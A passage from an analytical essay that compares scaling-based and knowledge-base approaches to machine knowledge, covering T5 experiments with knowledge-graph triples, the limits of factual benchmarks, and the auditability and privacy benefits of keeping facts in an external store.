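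Branwen disagrees with Lenat and Marcus about a great deal, but they have a similar view that knowledge is powerful when one general rule replaces many separate facts. Branwen gives the example of addition. A network could probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it needs for a general method of adding, but it could never memorise every sum on the internet. With enough examples, the method takes less space than memorising the sums, and the network learns it. In Cyc, a single rule says that two kinds of living thing don't overlap unless one is a subtype of the other. Without this rule, Cyc would need about a hundred million separate statements to cover just the 10,000 most common kinds.

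In both theories, a compact rule is better than a long list, but they differ on whether training or people should supply it. Wikidata is mostly a long list. Knowing that Pulp Fiction won the Palme d'Or doesn't help anyone work out what won the following year. So neither theory implies that millions more triples would make a model better at reasoning, and the T5 results match both theories. Training on film triples greatly improved recall of single facts but barely helped with questions that chain them. Moiseev and colleagues suggest that showing the model how triples connect, instead of presenting them one at a time, might help more with chained questions. The medical exercises built from paths through a graph were an attempt at this, and they helped much more on questions from the same graph than on outside exams.

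This limits what a factual benchmark can show about general capability. A text-only T5 that is 1.7 times larger would probably also be somewhat better at summarising, translating and following an argument. A T5 with triples matches that larger model on FreebaseQA but may not match it on any other task. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, noting that more training computation tends to improve a model at many things, while most of the alternatives help in one area.

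If the gain on factual questions disappeared with scale, that would not refute Lenat and Marcus either. They want general rules and a program that reasons with them, and the experiments with triples included neither. It would count against the narrower claim that large models need a list of well-known facts to get those facts right. Similarly, a persistent gain on private or very recent facts would not count against Sutton or Branwen, because a model cannot work out what a particular hospital prescribed last Tuesday, however much computation it uses.

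### Reasons other than accuracy

A knowledge base might be worth having even if it never raised a score. Lenat and Marcus stress that a trustworthy system should record the source of each fact, revise its conclusions when the facts change and, in critical uses, tell people when it retracts an earlier answer. Putting triples in the prompt makes some of this possible. If the operator logs which triples went into each answer, then after correcting a triple they can find the answers that may also need correcting. There is no such record if the model learned the triple in training.

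How much auditing this allows depends on the system. A log records which facts the model received, but the model may not have used them, since the commonsense systems kept their scores even when their graphs were scrambled. Cyc's answers, by contrast, consist of the steps that led to them. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for causal chains that could explain statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. One chain from a mutation to early osteoporosis predicted slightly raised vitamin D as an intermediate step, which researchers could check in the patients' records.

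A chain of reasoning can be wrong even when every step is visible, as Lenat and Marcus acknowledge, because most of Cyc's rules are only usually true. If each of ten steps holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain holds only about 60% of the time. A person can still find the weak step, though, because the chain is visible.

The main privacy benefit is control. A hospital can keep patients' records in a database, limit each doctor's queries to the records that doctor may see, and delete a record when the law requires it. It can't do this reliably with facts stored in a model's parameters. But the retrieved facts still go into a prompt, so if someone outside the hospital runs the model, they can read them.

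Most of these benefits don't depend on triples. An operator can also correct, log, restrict and delete ordinary documents, and documents need no extraction step that might lose or garble facts. Triples are better when people need complete lists, or when the same fact would otherwise appear in many documents, because it then has to be corrected only once. Building a large knowledge base by hand can take enormous effort (Cyc took 2,000 person-years), so triples make most sense for organisations that already keep such records in a database and only need to connect the model to it.
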